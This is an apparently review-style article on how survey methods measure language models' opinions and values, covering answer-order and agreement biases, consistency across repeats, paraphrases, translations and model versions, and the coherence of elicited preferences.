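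Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) rewrote survey questions in ways known to shift people's answers and checked whether models' answers shifted in the same direction. They also made changes that people ignore, such as typing errors. According to the summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), nine models tested on 2,578 pairs of questions generally did not follow the human pattern. Training on human feedback made models less sensitive to the changes that affect people and more sensitive to those that don't. Researchers surveying models therefore can't rely on the precautions pollsters take against human habits.

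Later tests also found these habits, but in different directions. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, objected that the earlier test of acquiescence used only 176 questions and added phrases such as "wouldn't you agree", which influence people's answers too. Braun's own test used 37,975 variations of questions about mainly legal texts and found a bias towards "no" in English, whereas people tend towards "yes". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no".

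The evidence on order is similarly mixed. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine tuned models on 62 questions from the World Values Survey, repeating each version 25 times. All nine favoured the last option, as people do when they hear a list read aloud. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it was listed last as when it was listed first. Larger models were more consistent when the prompt changed. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often kept the same answer distribution on more than half of the questions, compared with under 5% for the smallest Llama. But reversing the scale was among the changes that made all of them less consistent.

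The direction of the bias probably depends on the model, the option labels and how answers are collected. Dominguez-Olmedo's group found a bias toward A, normally the first option, when they read token probabilities from lettered lists, mostly using base models. Rupprecht and colleagues found a preference for the last option when they collected written answers to numbered lists from tuned models. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias by subtracting a standard amount and have to measure it in each study.

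Response habits can also be mistaken for a personality. Many psychological questionnaires include reverse-keyed items, where agreement counts against the trait. For example, someone who agrees with "I am talkative" should disagree with "I am quiet". *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the two kinds of item from 56 models and from people. Among people, average agreement with the two kinds had a strong negative correlation (−0.69 to −0.82), as it should. Among models the correlation was positive (0.61 to 0.81), so models that agreed more with the items for a trait also tended to agree more with the items against it. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variance in models' answers and 9–16% of the variance in people's. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews the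 main figures.

### Stable scores and changed answers

The most favourable recent evidence on option order comes from *AuAu* by Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026). They gave 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, statements from 15 questionnaires on authoritarian attitudes, and scored each model by the share of its answers that were authoritarian. When they reversed the order of the options, the average score rose by only 0.03, and the models' scores under the two orders had a correlation of 0.93. They concluded that order did not significantly affect their results.

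This is good evidence that the questionnaires rank models in much the same way under both orders. The models could still have given different answers to individual statements, because the correlation is based on each model's average over many statements, and changes in opposite directions cancel out.

A model's average score can stay the same even when all its answers change. In an extreme case, a scale might have ten statements in favour of authoritarianism and ten against it, and a model might always pick the last option. The model would agree with all twenty statements when "strongly agree" comes last and disagree with all twenty when the researcher reverses the options, but it would score 50% both times. Einwiller and colleagues point out that their questionnaires mix statements of both kinds, which helps to protect the score from such habits. This mix also makes the habits hard to detect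 from the score.

A correlation is also unaffected by any shift that all models share. If three models score 20%, 30% and 40% in one order and 35%, 45% and 55% in the other, the correlation is still 1. The average shift in the authoritarianism study was small, but the interval around it ran from −0.06 to 0.13, and a shift of 0.13 would be large compared with the differences between many of the models. When models wrote out their reasoning and other models then rated their agreement, the correlation between orders was lower, at 0.73.

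Stable rankings don't have to come from stable values either. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two acceptable courses of action representing opposite cultural values. The models' ranking held across topics, roles, languages and sampling temperatures, even when scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. But the order of the options never changed in the main study. In 129 of the 141 items where a simple word-based check could tell which option counted towards the score, that option came second. A model that tended to choose the second option would therefore score high on every topic and keep its rank. The researchers acknowledge this possibility. A pilot found no substantial effect of order, but they no longer have the records needed to judge how sensitive it was.

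A stable ranking may be enough to say that one model gives more authoritarian answers than another on a certain questionnaire. Survey matching requires the actual percentages, because a model at 55% and a model at 85% resemble different groups of people. A claim that a model holds an opinion on one issue requires its answer on that issue to stay the same when the order changes.

### Does shuffling the options repair the method?

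One remedy for order effects is to randomise the order and average the results. *QSTN* (2025) describes software that does this automatically and, according to the paper, makes performance "robust and independent of ordering". *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the options moved models' average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a study that used a single order could have been wrong by a wide margin. The researchers then used each order for half of the samples, so that neither order would decide the result.

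Averaging over both answer orders removes the advantage of a particular position, but the result may still not reflect an opinion. Consider a model that always picks option A on a yes/no question. It says yes every time when "yes" is listed first, and no every time when "no" is listed first. Its average is 50/50, the same as for a model that is indifferent between the two answers, so it closely matches the group that splits 55/45. Averaging has hidden the model's position bias and made its answers look like the opinion of a divided public.

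Averaging over answer orders can also hide a real lean. Suppose the content of a question makes "yes" four times as likely as "no", and being listed first multiplies an option's odds by 20. With "yes" first, the odds are 80 to 1 and the model picks "yes" 98.8% of the time. With "no" first, the odds are 4 to 20 and it picks "yes" 16.7% of the time. The average is about 58%, whereas the content alone would give 80%. A nearly even result after shuffling therefore doesn't prove that a model has no lean. This could explain part of what Dominguez-Olmedo's group found in small models with a strong A-bias. It explains less well the results for larger base models, whose answers were often close to even before any averaging.

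In this example, averaging the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities would recover the ratio of 4 to 1. That assumes the two influences multiply, and it requires token probabilities, which commercial services rarely provide, as Didenko and colleagues note. They recommend a simpler check, the conflict rate, which is the share of questions on which the model's choice changes when the two options swap places. The model that always answers A has a conflict rate of 100%. A rate of 0% means the model picks the same content in both orders, so at least the order of the options isn't determining its choices.

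Newer models may often pass a test that reverses the order of the answer options. In *Stance Drift* (2026), reversing the options visibly changed individual results but moved the overall measure only from 0.570 to 0.584. This result and the small average shift in the authoritarianism study suggest that order is now a modest problem for some aggregate scores. Neither result includes the conflict rate (how often the two orders produce conflicting answers), which is needed to support a claim about a single opinion.

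Shuffling the answer options doesn't remove the other format effects. A model that tends to agree will do so wherever "agree" appears on the list, and the pattern that Meyer's group found persisted when they reversed the response scale. The answer read from a model's first token can still contradict its written answer in every order. When they weren't forced to choose, most of Röttger's models usually replied that they had no opinion to express, and reordering the four options on the Political Compass Test doesn't add that reply.

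## Does the model answer the same way when asked again or in other words?

A person who supports abortion rights should give much the same answer when an interviewer repeats the question or words it differently. Whether a language model does so depends on what changes between prompts. In the simplest test, researchers send the same prompt many times. They may also paraphrase the question, or keep it and change the tone of the instructions or the description of the respondent ("an average human being", "a world citizen"). They may translate the question, which should preserve its meaning. The developer may also replace the model with a new version, sometimes under the same name. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, so calling it "consistent" means little without specifying the test.

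### Repeating the same prompt

How much a model's answers to the same prompt vary depends on its temperature, a setting that controls how the software picks each token. At temperature 1, the software picks each token with the probability the model gives it. At lower temperatures it picks the more likely tokens more often, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%. At temperature 1, two runs agree 52% of the time. At 0.2, the odds of "yes" rise from 1.5 to 1 to about 7.6 to 1 (1.5 to the fifth power), and two runs agree 79% of the time. At zero, they always agree, even if the probabilities are 51% and 49%.

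Perfect agreement at temperature zero results from the setting and doesn't show how strongly the model favours its answer. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, kept the temperature at 1 for this reason. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, points out that commercial services can return different text even at zero. This variation doesn't measure the strength of a preference either.

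With ordinary sampling, single answers are only moderately repeatable. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports that 50 models, given three questionnaire items twice with identical prompts, repeated their exact answer 70.5% of the time. Averages over 35 repeated items were much steadier, with a correlation of 0.915 across models, because averaging partly cancels out the chance variation in single answers.

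Researchers can reduce the noise by sampling more answers. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that the measured gap between a model's answers and human answers settled only after about 100 samples. Several of the studies below used ten or fewer.

Rerunning a model is also different from interviewing a person again weeks later. By then the person may have forgotten the first answer, heard new arguments or changed mood, so a repeated answer shows that the view has lasted. A model keeps nothing from one separate call to the next, so if nobody has changed it, a run next year draws on the same probabilities as a run today.

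Plisiecki and colleagues' results fit this account. They gave 41 models the same self-description questions that another study had used eight months earlier. Answers to single questions correlated at 0.56 with the earlier answers, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.53 for questions repeated within the earlier study. Scores averaged over 24 questions correlated at 0.93. So although *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that 23 of 31 models met or exceeded a human retest figure of 0.78, the models passed an easier test than the people did.

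A model can also give nearly the same answers when a question is repeated but different ones when the prompt changes. In an audit of a system called JEV, *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) found an intraclass correlation of 0.997 over 30 calls, where 1 would mean that repetition added no variation. Yet JEV's answers changed with the language of the question and the persona in the prompt.

### When the model itself changes

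Developers change their models, and users may not notice. For 30 days in September and October 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot set-ups twice a day to score the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents, from −5 to +5. Two same-day runs of the same chatbot differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.55 points, depending on the chatbot. Different chatbots differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points, except for two settings of Claude Opus 5, which differed from each other about as much as each differed between its own runs.

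Most of the set-ups' responses changed little over time. Responses from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than responses from the same day, probably because Vasilyev reshuffled the list of actions each day. After another 24 days, the difference had usually grown by only 0.06 to 0.14 points.

Mistral was the exception. A mid-month change to its chat service shifted its scores, and responses 25 days apart differed by about a full point. Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different knowledge cutoff on six days, and its scores changed on exactly those days. The interfaces showed little or no sign of these changes.

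Answers can also change between openly announced releases. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) ran the same scripted conversations with Grok 3 in February and Grok 4.3 in July. The newer release no longer accommodated liberal users but still accommodated conservative ones. Grok 3 is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the February runs.

A new version that answers differently is more like a new respondent than a person who keeps changing sides. A finding about "Grok" or "Claude" therefore applies to one release at one time, and any test for change between versions needs an estimate of how much answers vary within a single version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a rare example, a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions from March and June 2023. The comparison found large changes on several tasks and also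 reported how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again (2.8% and 7.0%).

### Paraphrase and translation

Early tests found that models answered paraphrased questions inconsistently. Röttger and colleagues, for example, got contradictory answers from GPT-3.5. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, including paraphrases and translations between English and Chinese, German or Japanese. They tested GPT-4o and several open models, and gave some of the American questions to 165 people.

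Moore and colleagues' inconsistency score measures the average distance of the answer distributions for different versions of a question from a central distribution. It is 0 if every version gets the same distribution, and about 0.46 if a model switches completely between two answers. On this measure, models with 34 billion or more parameters were at least as consistent as the human participants across paraphrases and across related questions on one topic. They were also fairly consistent across languages and between multiple-choice and open-ended answers, but the study had no human figures for those comparisons.

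Consistency depended on the topic. Across related questions, the chat version of Llama 3 70B had an inconsistency score of about 0 on women's rights but about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum. The human participants were also inconsistent on euthanasia. Models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving, although the difference was small for GPT-4o. This makes the results less encouraging for survey matching, because a poll can distinguish groups of people only on questions where they disagree.

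The score also has a weakness that favours models. Each person gave a single answer, so a person who switched from yes to no received the full penalty. For models, Moore and colleagues used the probabilities that the models assigned to the option letters. A model that moves from 60/40 to 40/60 also reverses its preferred answer but receives less than a fifth of the maximum penalty, and a model that splits every question 50/50 scores as perfectly consistent. This may partly explain why base models, which often spread their answers evenly, scored as more consistent than tuned ones. Averaged over topics, inconsistency was 0.12 for the base version of Llama 3, 0.19 for the chat version and 0.29 for people.

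Another test of consistency is whether a model's answers differ less from run to run than they do from other models' answers. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, asked eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 42 questions about matters such as human nature, morality and the purpose of life. Each model answered every question ten times, with the options reshuffled each time. On average, two runs of the same model chose different options on 13% of questions, compared with 22% for runs of two different models.

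Every model's answers were closer to its own answers in other runs than to those of other models, so the answers carry information about which model gave them. The margin is modest, with five or six differences on 42 questions between runs of one model and about nine between runs of different models. Claude Opus 5 changed its answer on 5% of questions and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 21%.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also paraphrased all 18 items of a second questionnaire, about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The models' average scores under the two wordings had a correlation of 0.99, but pooling four scales with different typical scores pushes that figure up. The average difference between the two wordings is more informative, and it was still small, at 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 5.

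The answers moved more when the context changed. A prompt that made the model a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes shifted many positions on the 42-question survey, and so did a 60-message conversation between two copies of a model. The shift under the role prompt shows that answers given in one role don't hold across every role the model can take. It isn't evidence that the measurement is unreliable, because a role prompt is arguably a request for different answers.

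Models differ more in how consistently they answer across translations than across paraphrases. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss referendum questions to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of votes and Claude on 93.8%, compared with 58.3% for Llama and 50.0% for Mistral. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, though it declined to answer 42% of the Romansh questions.

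Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass Test to five models in English, Spanish and French. On each axis of the test, four or five of the ten pairs of models switched order when the language changed from English to Spanish or French, though some of these pairs were already close together in English. The broad pattern also appeared with new translations, so the official translations can't fully explain it. But the size and sometimes the direction of particular shifts depended on the wording and the questionnaire.

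Levy Yeyati and colleagues also cite a study by Weeber and colleagues, which found that models' answers hardly differed across five European languages. That study started with fifteen models and kept only the six that passed its robustness checks, so it is good evidence that models with otherwise steady answers keep them in translation, but not that models in general do.

### Tone and the cultural map

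Some of the best-known claims about models' values come from placing models on the Inglehart–Welzel Cultural Map, a map of the world's cultures. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) asked five versions of GPT ten questions from international values surveys, on subjects such as trust, the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable. They used the map's standard procedure to turn the answers into two coordinates. One runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and environmental protection, and the other from traditional to secular values.

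On a cultural map of 107 countries and territories, the GPT models were closest to English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Tao and colleagues averaged the results for every version except GPT-3 over ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "average human being" and "typical person", and saw no systematic effect of the wording. They cautioned that this was not a comprehensive test.

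Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with 12 models and also varied the tone. They put each of the ten descriptions in neutral, friendly and combative instructions, making 30 wordings. The friendly ones included phrases like "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", while the combative ones told the model to answer "directly and decisively". Tone alone moved Mistral 7B by as much as 2.41 map units, about the same as the average distance between GPT-4o and a country in Tao and colleagues' study (2.42). Qwen2.5-3B moved least, by at most 0.11.

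Nguyen and Ahmad then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model on each question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (seed noise + prompt noise) / spread between models

Seed noise is the standard deviation of the model's answers over ten runs of one prompt, each with a different random seed. Prompt noise is the standard deviation over the 30 wordings. The spread between models is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers to the question. A ratio above 1, which is meant to show that noise exceeds the signal, occurred in 49 of 117 model-question pairs (42%). Three more pairs had no ratio because Llama 3.1 8B declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model developed for Arabic, declined the one on national pride.

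The result depends heavily on the way the formula combines the two kinds of noise. Suppose that seed noise is 0.3, prompt noise is 0.9 and the spread between models is 1.0. Adding the noises gives a ratio of 1.2, so the answer fails. But independent errors partly cancel, and the usual way to combine them is to take the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.3² + 0.9²) / 1.0 ≈ 0.95

The answer now passes on the same data. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that their sum is an upper bound on the noise, and they treat this as making the test strict. But it makes the test lenient toward their main claim. If the upper bound on the noise-to-signal ratio is below 1, the answer is safe, but if it is above 1, the true noise may still be smaller than the signal. Recalculating their published figures with independent errors leaves about 37 pairs (32%) above 1 instead of 49, with a few too close to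 call.

The formula may also count some noise twice for the GPT models. Nguyen and Ahmad ran these models at their default temperature throughout, so the variation across wordings already includes random variation between runs. On the abortion question, GPT-4o's seed noise was 1.03 and its prompt noise was 0.98, so changing the wording may have added no variation. The formula still adds the two figures and gives a ratio of 1.38, while seed noise alone would give 0.71. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratios are too low because its settings were deterministic, which made its seed noise zero on every question.

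The ratio also depends on which models are in the panel, because its denominator is the spread between models. A model with a noise of 0.95 has a ratio of 0.95 if the spread is 1.0. If the researchers replaced the other models with ones that resemble each other more and the spread fell to 0.5, its ratio would rise to 1.9, though its own answers would be no less steady. A claim that a model resembles Finland and not Jordan requires the noise to be small compared with the differences between countries, not the spread between models.

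### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Moore and colleagues based their favourable conclusion on models with at least 34 billion parameters, while nine of Nguyen and Ahmad's 12 models had 8 billion or fewer. Those nine had ratios above 1 on 40 of 87 valid pairs (46%), compared with 9 of 30 (30%) for the three commercial models. Size doesn't explain all of the difference, since GPT-4o had ratios above 1 on six of its ten questions and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on only two.

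The studies largely agree that models are less consistent on disputed topics. Abortion had the highest median ratio of Nguyen and Ahmad's ten questions, and euthanasia was among the least consistent topics for Moore's group. An average over many easy questions will make a model look more consistent than it is on the disputed ones.

The metrics also measure different things. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different number from its reference answer under 25 of the 29 other wordings. It would look very inconsistent by a count of changed answers, like the one in the worldviews study. But its noise-to-signal ratio was only 0.57, because most of the changes were small on the ten-point scale and answers differed widely between the models in the panel.

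Broad positions also stay stable under variations that change individual answers. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map fell in the self-expression half under neutral wording. In Vasilyev's study, all five set-ups produced the same ranking of the four presidential administrations. The evidence therefore better supports claims about the general direction of many current models' answers than claims about exact coordinates or a stance on one controversial issue.

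### Consistent and still wrong

Both Moore's group and Nguyen and Ahmad describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient for the stronger claims. A lookup table of poll results would pass every repetition test. Qwen2.5-3B was the most consistent model on the cultural map, but its coordinates were so extreme that they were above the range of the published chart.

Stable answers can also be wrong when researchers use a model to simulate people. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026) reports a test in which three models were given six facts about each of 340 Americans and asked to predict how each person had answered two questions about vaccines. Huang and Lee ran the basic prompt ten times and measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.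 Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.97 and 0.98 on both questions, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 and 0.77. The low temperature of 0.2 will have raised all these figures.

Claude's predictions were consistent, but they badly misrepresented the sample. Claude predicted that 34% of respondents would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4% had.

Huang and Lee also tried to improve the predictions by rewriting the prompt as a formal survey record. On the question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, this raised Claude's agreement with individual respondents by 0.046 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But it increased the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual distributions by 0.036. For the other two models, the formal prompt brought the distributions closer together.

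The two measures can move in opposite directions because one compares the overall split of answers and the other checks each person's answer. Suppose four people answer yes, yes, no, no. A model that predicts no, no, yes, yes matches the 50/50 split but gets every person wrong. If a new prompt makes it predict yes, yes, yes, no, it gets three people right, but its split is now 75/25.

Huang and Lee reran the basic and formal prompts one to two months later. Agreement with individuals changed by at most 0.043 for any model. On vaccine safety, however, the distance from the respondents' distribution under the basic prompt fell by 0.085 for GPT-5.4-mini and rose by 0.044 for Claude. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had changed or the results had varied between runs. Researchers claiming a lasting match with a poll therefore have to retest that match, because steady agreement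 with individuals doesn't guarantee it.

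## Do answers to different questions form a consistent outlook?

A model could give stable answers to every question on a survey and still lack an outlook. Values connect answers to different questions. For example, people who want religion to play a stronger role in society are more likely than others to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. If a model agreed with Canadians on ten issues because it shared their values, it should also tend to agree with them on an eleventh. Alignment scores can't show such connections because they average over separate questions.

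### Two matching toplines and a missing connection

Suppose 60% of people answer yes to one question and 60% answer yes to another. The table shows how people might combine the two answers, and how two models might combine them over many runs.

| First and second answer | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 50% | 36% | 60% |
| Yes, no | 10% | 24% | 0% |
| No, yes | 10% | 24% | 0% |
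| No, no | 30% | 16% | 40% |
| Yes to each question | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Correlation between answers | 0.58 | 0 | 1 |

Both models exactly match the overall percentages for both questions and get a perfect alignment score of 1. But among people who answer yes to the first question, 83% also answer yes to the second, compared with 25% of those who answer no to the first. In model A, the second answer is yes 60% of the time, whatever the first answer was. In model B, the first answer completely determines the second.

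The usual procedure produces Model A because researchers typically put each question to the model in a separate call. If the rest of the prompt stays the same, answers to different questions are statistically independent across runs, however well the model matches the survey's overall percentages for each question. To study how answers relate to each other, researchers have to ask many questions in one conversation, describe a different respondent in each prompt, or treat the model as one individual and check whether its choices are consistent.

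### Correlations between a model's own answers

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small open models. Each model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, and each repetition of the conversation counted as one respondent. The study then calculated the correlation between answers to every pair of questions, once across people and once across conversations. Its new measure, self-correlation distance, combines the differences between the two sets of correlations into one number, which is 0 if the sets are identical.

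When a Mistral model explained its reasoning before each answer, its average answers were about as close to Americans' as Western countries' averages are to each other. The mean squared difference was 0.022, compared with 0.009 to 0.024 between Western countries. But its self-correlation distance from Americans was 1.62, while the distances between human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Its answers were also too strongly correlated overall, so the Mistral model resembled model B more than model A.

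The study concludes that all the models gave overly rigid answers, but its figures are more mixed. On its measure of overall correlation strength, Americans scored about 1.66, while Llama 3 scored 0.90 when it gave only numbers and 1.70 when it also gave reasons. With reasons, its answers were about as strongly correlated as people's, but its self-correlation distance was still 1.29, which suggests that the correlations were between the wrong pairs of answers.

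Two features of the design complicate the comparison. First, the human correlations come from national samples of at least 1,200 people, and chance errors would enlarge the distance from them for a model with far fewer conversations. Second, each answer became part of the prompt for the next question, so if a model happened to give a religious answer early on, that answer may have influenced the later ones. Even correlations that matched the human ones perfectly could therefore show only that the model is consistent within a conversation, not that it brings the same outlook to every conversation.

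### Does agreement on some issues predict agreement on others?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind claims that a model is aligned with a culture. Stability means alignment doesn't depend on trivial features of the test. Extrapolability means agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. Steerability means a prompt can reliably make a model answer like people from a particular culture. The study used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. In the extrapolability and steerability tests, the models played people from named countries, so only the stability tests concern the models' own answers.

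For the first stability test, the researchers took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, each with a four-point scale. They reversed the scale, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. When all answers were converted to a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted them by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114.

That benchmark is easier to exceed than it seems. One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so a model would reach the benchmark by moving one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions. A model that gives a single answer can only move in whole steps, whereas national averages can differ by less than a step. Still, a shift of this size could change which country the model appears to resemble.

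The second stability test replaced questions about values with a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in pairs that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. There were 100 pairs for each of the six dimensions of national culture proposed by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. The five models then rated the letters. Khan and colleagues varied whether the models compared two letters or rated each alone, how many points the scale had, whether the models gave reasons first, and whether the prompt described a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

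Of the 24 combinations of a dimension and a change in method, 14 showed a statistically significant shift. Asking for reasons had a reported effect of 0.770 on preferences between long-term and short-term orientation, on a scale from −1 to 1, but 0.015 on power distance, which concerns the acceptance of hierarchy. Some of these changes in method are arguably not trivial, since an applicant and a hiring manager may want different things from a letter, and a model that reasons first may reach a better judgement. But a researcher who tried only one version could have reported a cultural preference that another version would not have shown.

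To test extrapolability, the researchers divided 65 countries among the five models. Each model answered a 24-question values survey as a typical person from each of its countries. The researchers grouped the countries by their scores on all six of Hofstede's dimensions, then regrouped them by every smaller set of those dimensions. They measured agreement between the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement.

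Groupings based on only a few dimensions agreed with the full grouping at close to chance level. Agreement rose above 0.8 when most of the dimensions were used, though some rise was inevitable because five of the six dimensions contain most of the data behind the full grouping. The same happened with real survey data from the 65 countries, and the models' groupings were, if anything, slightly more consistent, so the result doesn't show that models are less coherent than people. You can't predict much about a country's position on the other dimensions from its position on one or two, so a model that matches Canadians on individualism may not match them on anything else.

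In the steerability test, the models answered the 180 questions as people from 15 countries. With a plain instruction, the average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the distance between two countries. With a prompt that software had optimised on half of the questions, it was 1.94 times. Khan and colleagues call the answers "erratic" and "un-humanlike". However, the human data are country averages, which lie near the middle of the scale on many questions. A real Brazilian's answers would probably also be further from Brazil's average than Mexico's average is.

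### The case for coherent preferences

*Utility Engineering* reaches a much more favourable conclusion by testing whether a model's choices fit a single ranking. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the results.

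One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Three choices made by coin flips form a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1%.

The researchers also fitted a utility, a number for how good the model rates an outcome, to each of the 500 descriptions. To allow for inconsistent answers, they gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The predicted probability of choosing x over y is then

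P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average utilities are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The larger the language model, the better these utilities predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting.

Later work supports the finding. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and 92.1% of those about policy, so the coherence isn't limited to easy comparisons. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) used new sets of outcomes and also found that more capable models have more coherent preferences, though it cites another study in which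 models' preferences were only moderately coherent.

This is good evidence for the coherence premise, at least within one question format. *Utility Engineering* also concludes that the models have value systems that go beyond "parroting". Coherence alone doesn't establish this, because a model that had learned how people generally rank outcomes would also make consistent choices. The utilities of different models became more alike as the models became more capable, and the researchers suspect overlapping training data is the cause. Consistent rankings also don't show whether the rankings guide what models do.

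### What happens when the model can express indifference?

The most widely noticed result in *Utility Engineering* was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Nobody asked GPT-4o for this ratio. The researchers estimated the utility of saving N people from each country and fitted a curve of the form

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

with separate values of a and b for each country. They then looked for the numbers of people at which two countries' utilities are equal. If a is the same for both, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. With a = 1, a difference of 2.3 gives a ratio of 10 to 1, and with a = 0.5 a difference of 1.15 is enough. The method can therefore turn a modest difference in utility into a dramatic ratio.

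Khan's group suspected that the inequality came from forcing a choice. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving one person from each of two countries, for every pair of the same 11 countries, in both orders. When the scale had five points with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries received the same score. A hierarchy of countries appeared when the scale had four points and no midpoint.

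The retest shows that a model can rank lives unequally when forced to choose and still say that all lives count equally. But it doesn't directly refute the exchange rates, because it always compared one life with one life. If GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as ten American lives, it should prefer saving one Japanese person to saving five Americans even when "No preference" is available. Khan's group didn't test this. *Utility Engineering* had also anticipated that a model might deny such preferences when asked outright. On that reading, the model gives neutral answers because it was trained in what to say about equality, and the forced choices reveal a hidden preference. The data can't distinguish a hidden preference from a weak association that affects the answer only when the model has no better option.

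Mazeika, the first author of *Utility Engineering*, has defended the method in an online forum, though in reply to other critics. He argues, among other things, that behavioural economists also use forced choice, and that it can still detect indifference because a model with no preference can always pick the same position. If the model picks "A" in both orders, each outcome is chosen half of the time, so the two utilities are equal. This is a reasonable way to detect indifference, but it doesn't undermine the retest, which also presented every pair in both orders and still produced a hierarchy.

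In other replies, Mazeika explained that the prompt deliberately asks which of two pieces of news describes a better state of the world, and doesn't say that choosing one group means losing the other, so a model's choice doesn't necessarily show a willingness to trade lives. Mazeika also agreed that "there isn't a single utility function in the models", and reported that letting models reason first brought the exchange rates "much closer to 1". But Mazeika said the utilities were stable across different phrasings and throughout long coding sessions, as long as the model kept its default persona. The evidence therefore supports a coherent ranking under particular conditions, although the size of the differences between countries depends on how much the model reasons.

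### Do simulated respondents have coherent outlooks?

In studies of simulated respondents, a model answers as different people, for example a 50-year-old manager and then a 25-year-old clerk. The correlations between answers come mainly from differences between the descriptions. They show what the model has learned about which answers go together and for whom, not which answers it would give as itself.

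*Plausible but Not Valid* audits 37 models using a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about their work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. The researchers gave the models profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, education, position and type of employer, and asked the models to fill in the questionnaire as each person.

The simulated respondents' scores were mostly repeatable. Over 20 reruns of 30 profiles, the reliability of the models' scale scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.93, with a median of 0.87, compared with the human reference of 0.78.

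The audit then used factor analysis to see whether answers to the same groups of questions were correlated in the simulated and human data. It measured the similarity with Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match. To estimate how much similarity would arise by chance, the researchers shuffled the question labels 500 times and recalculated the coefficient each time.

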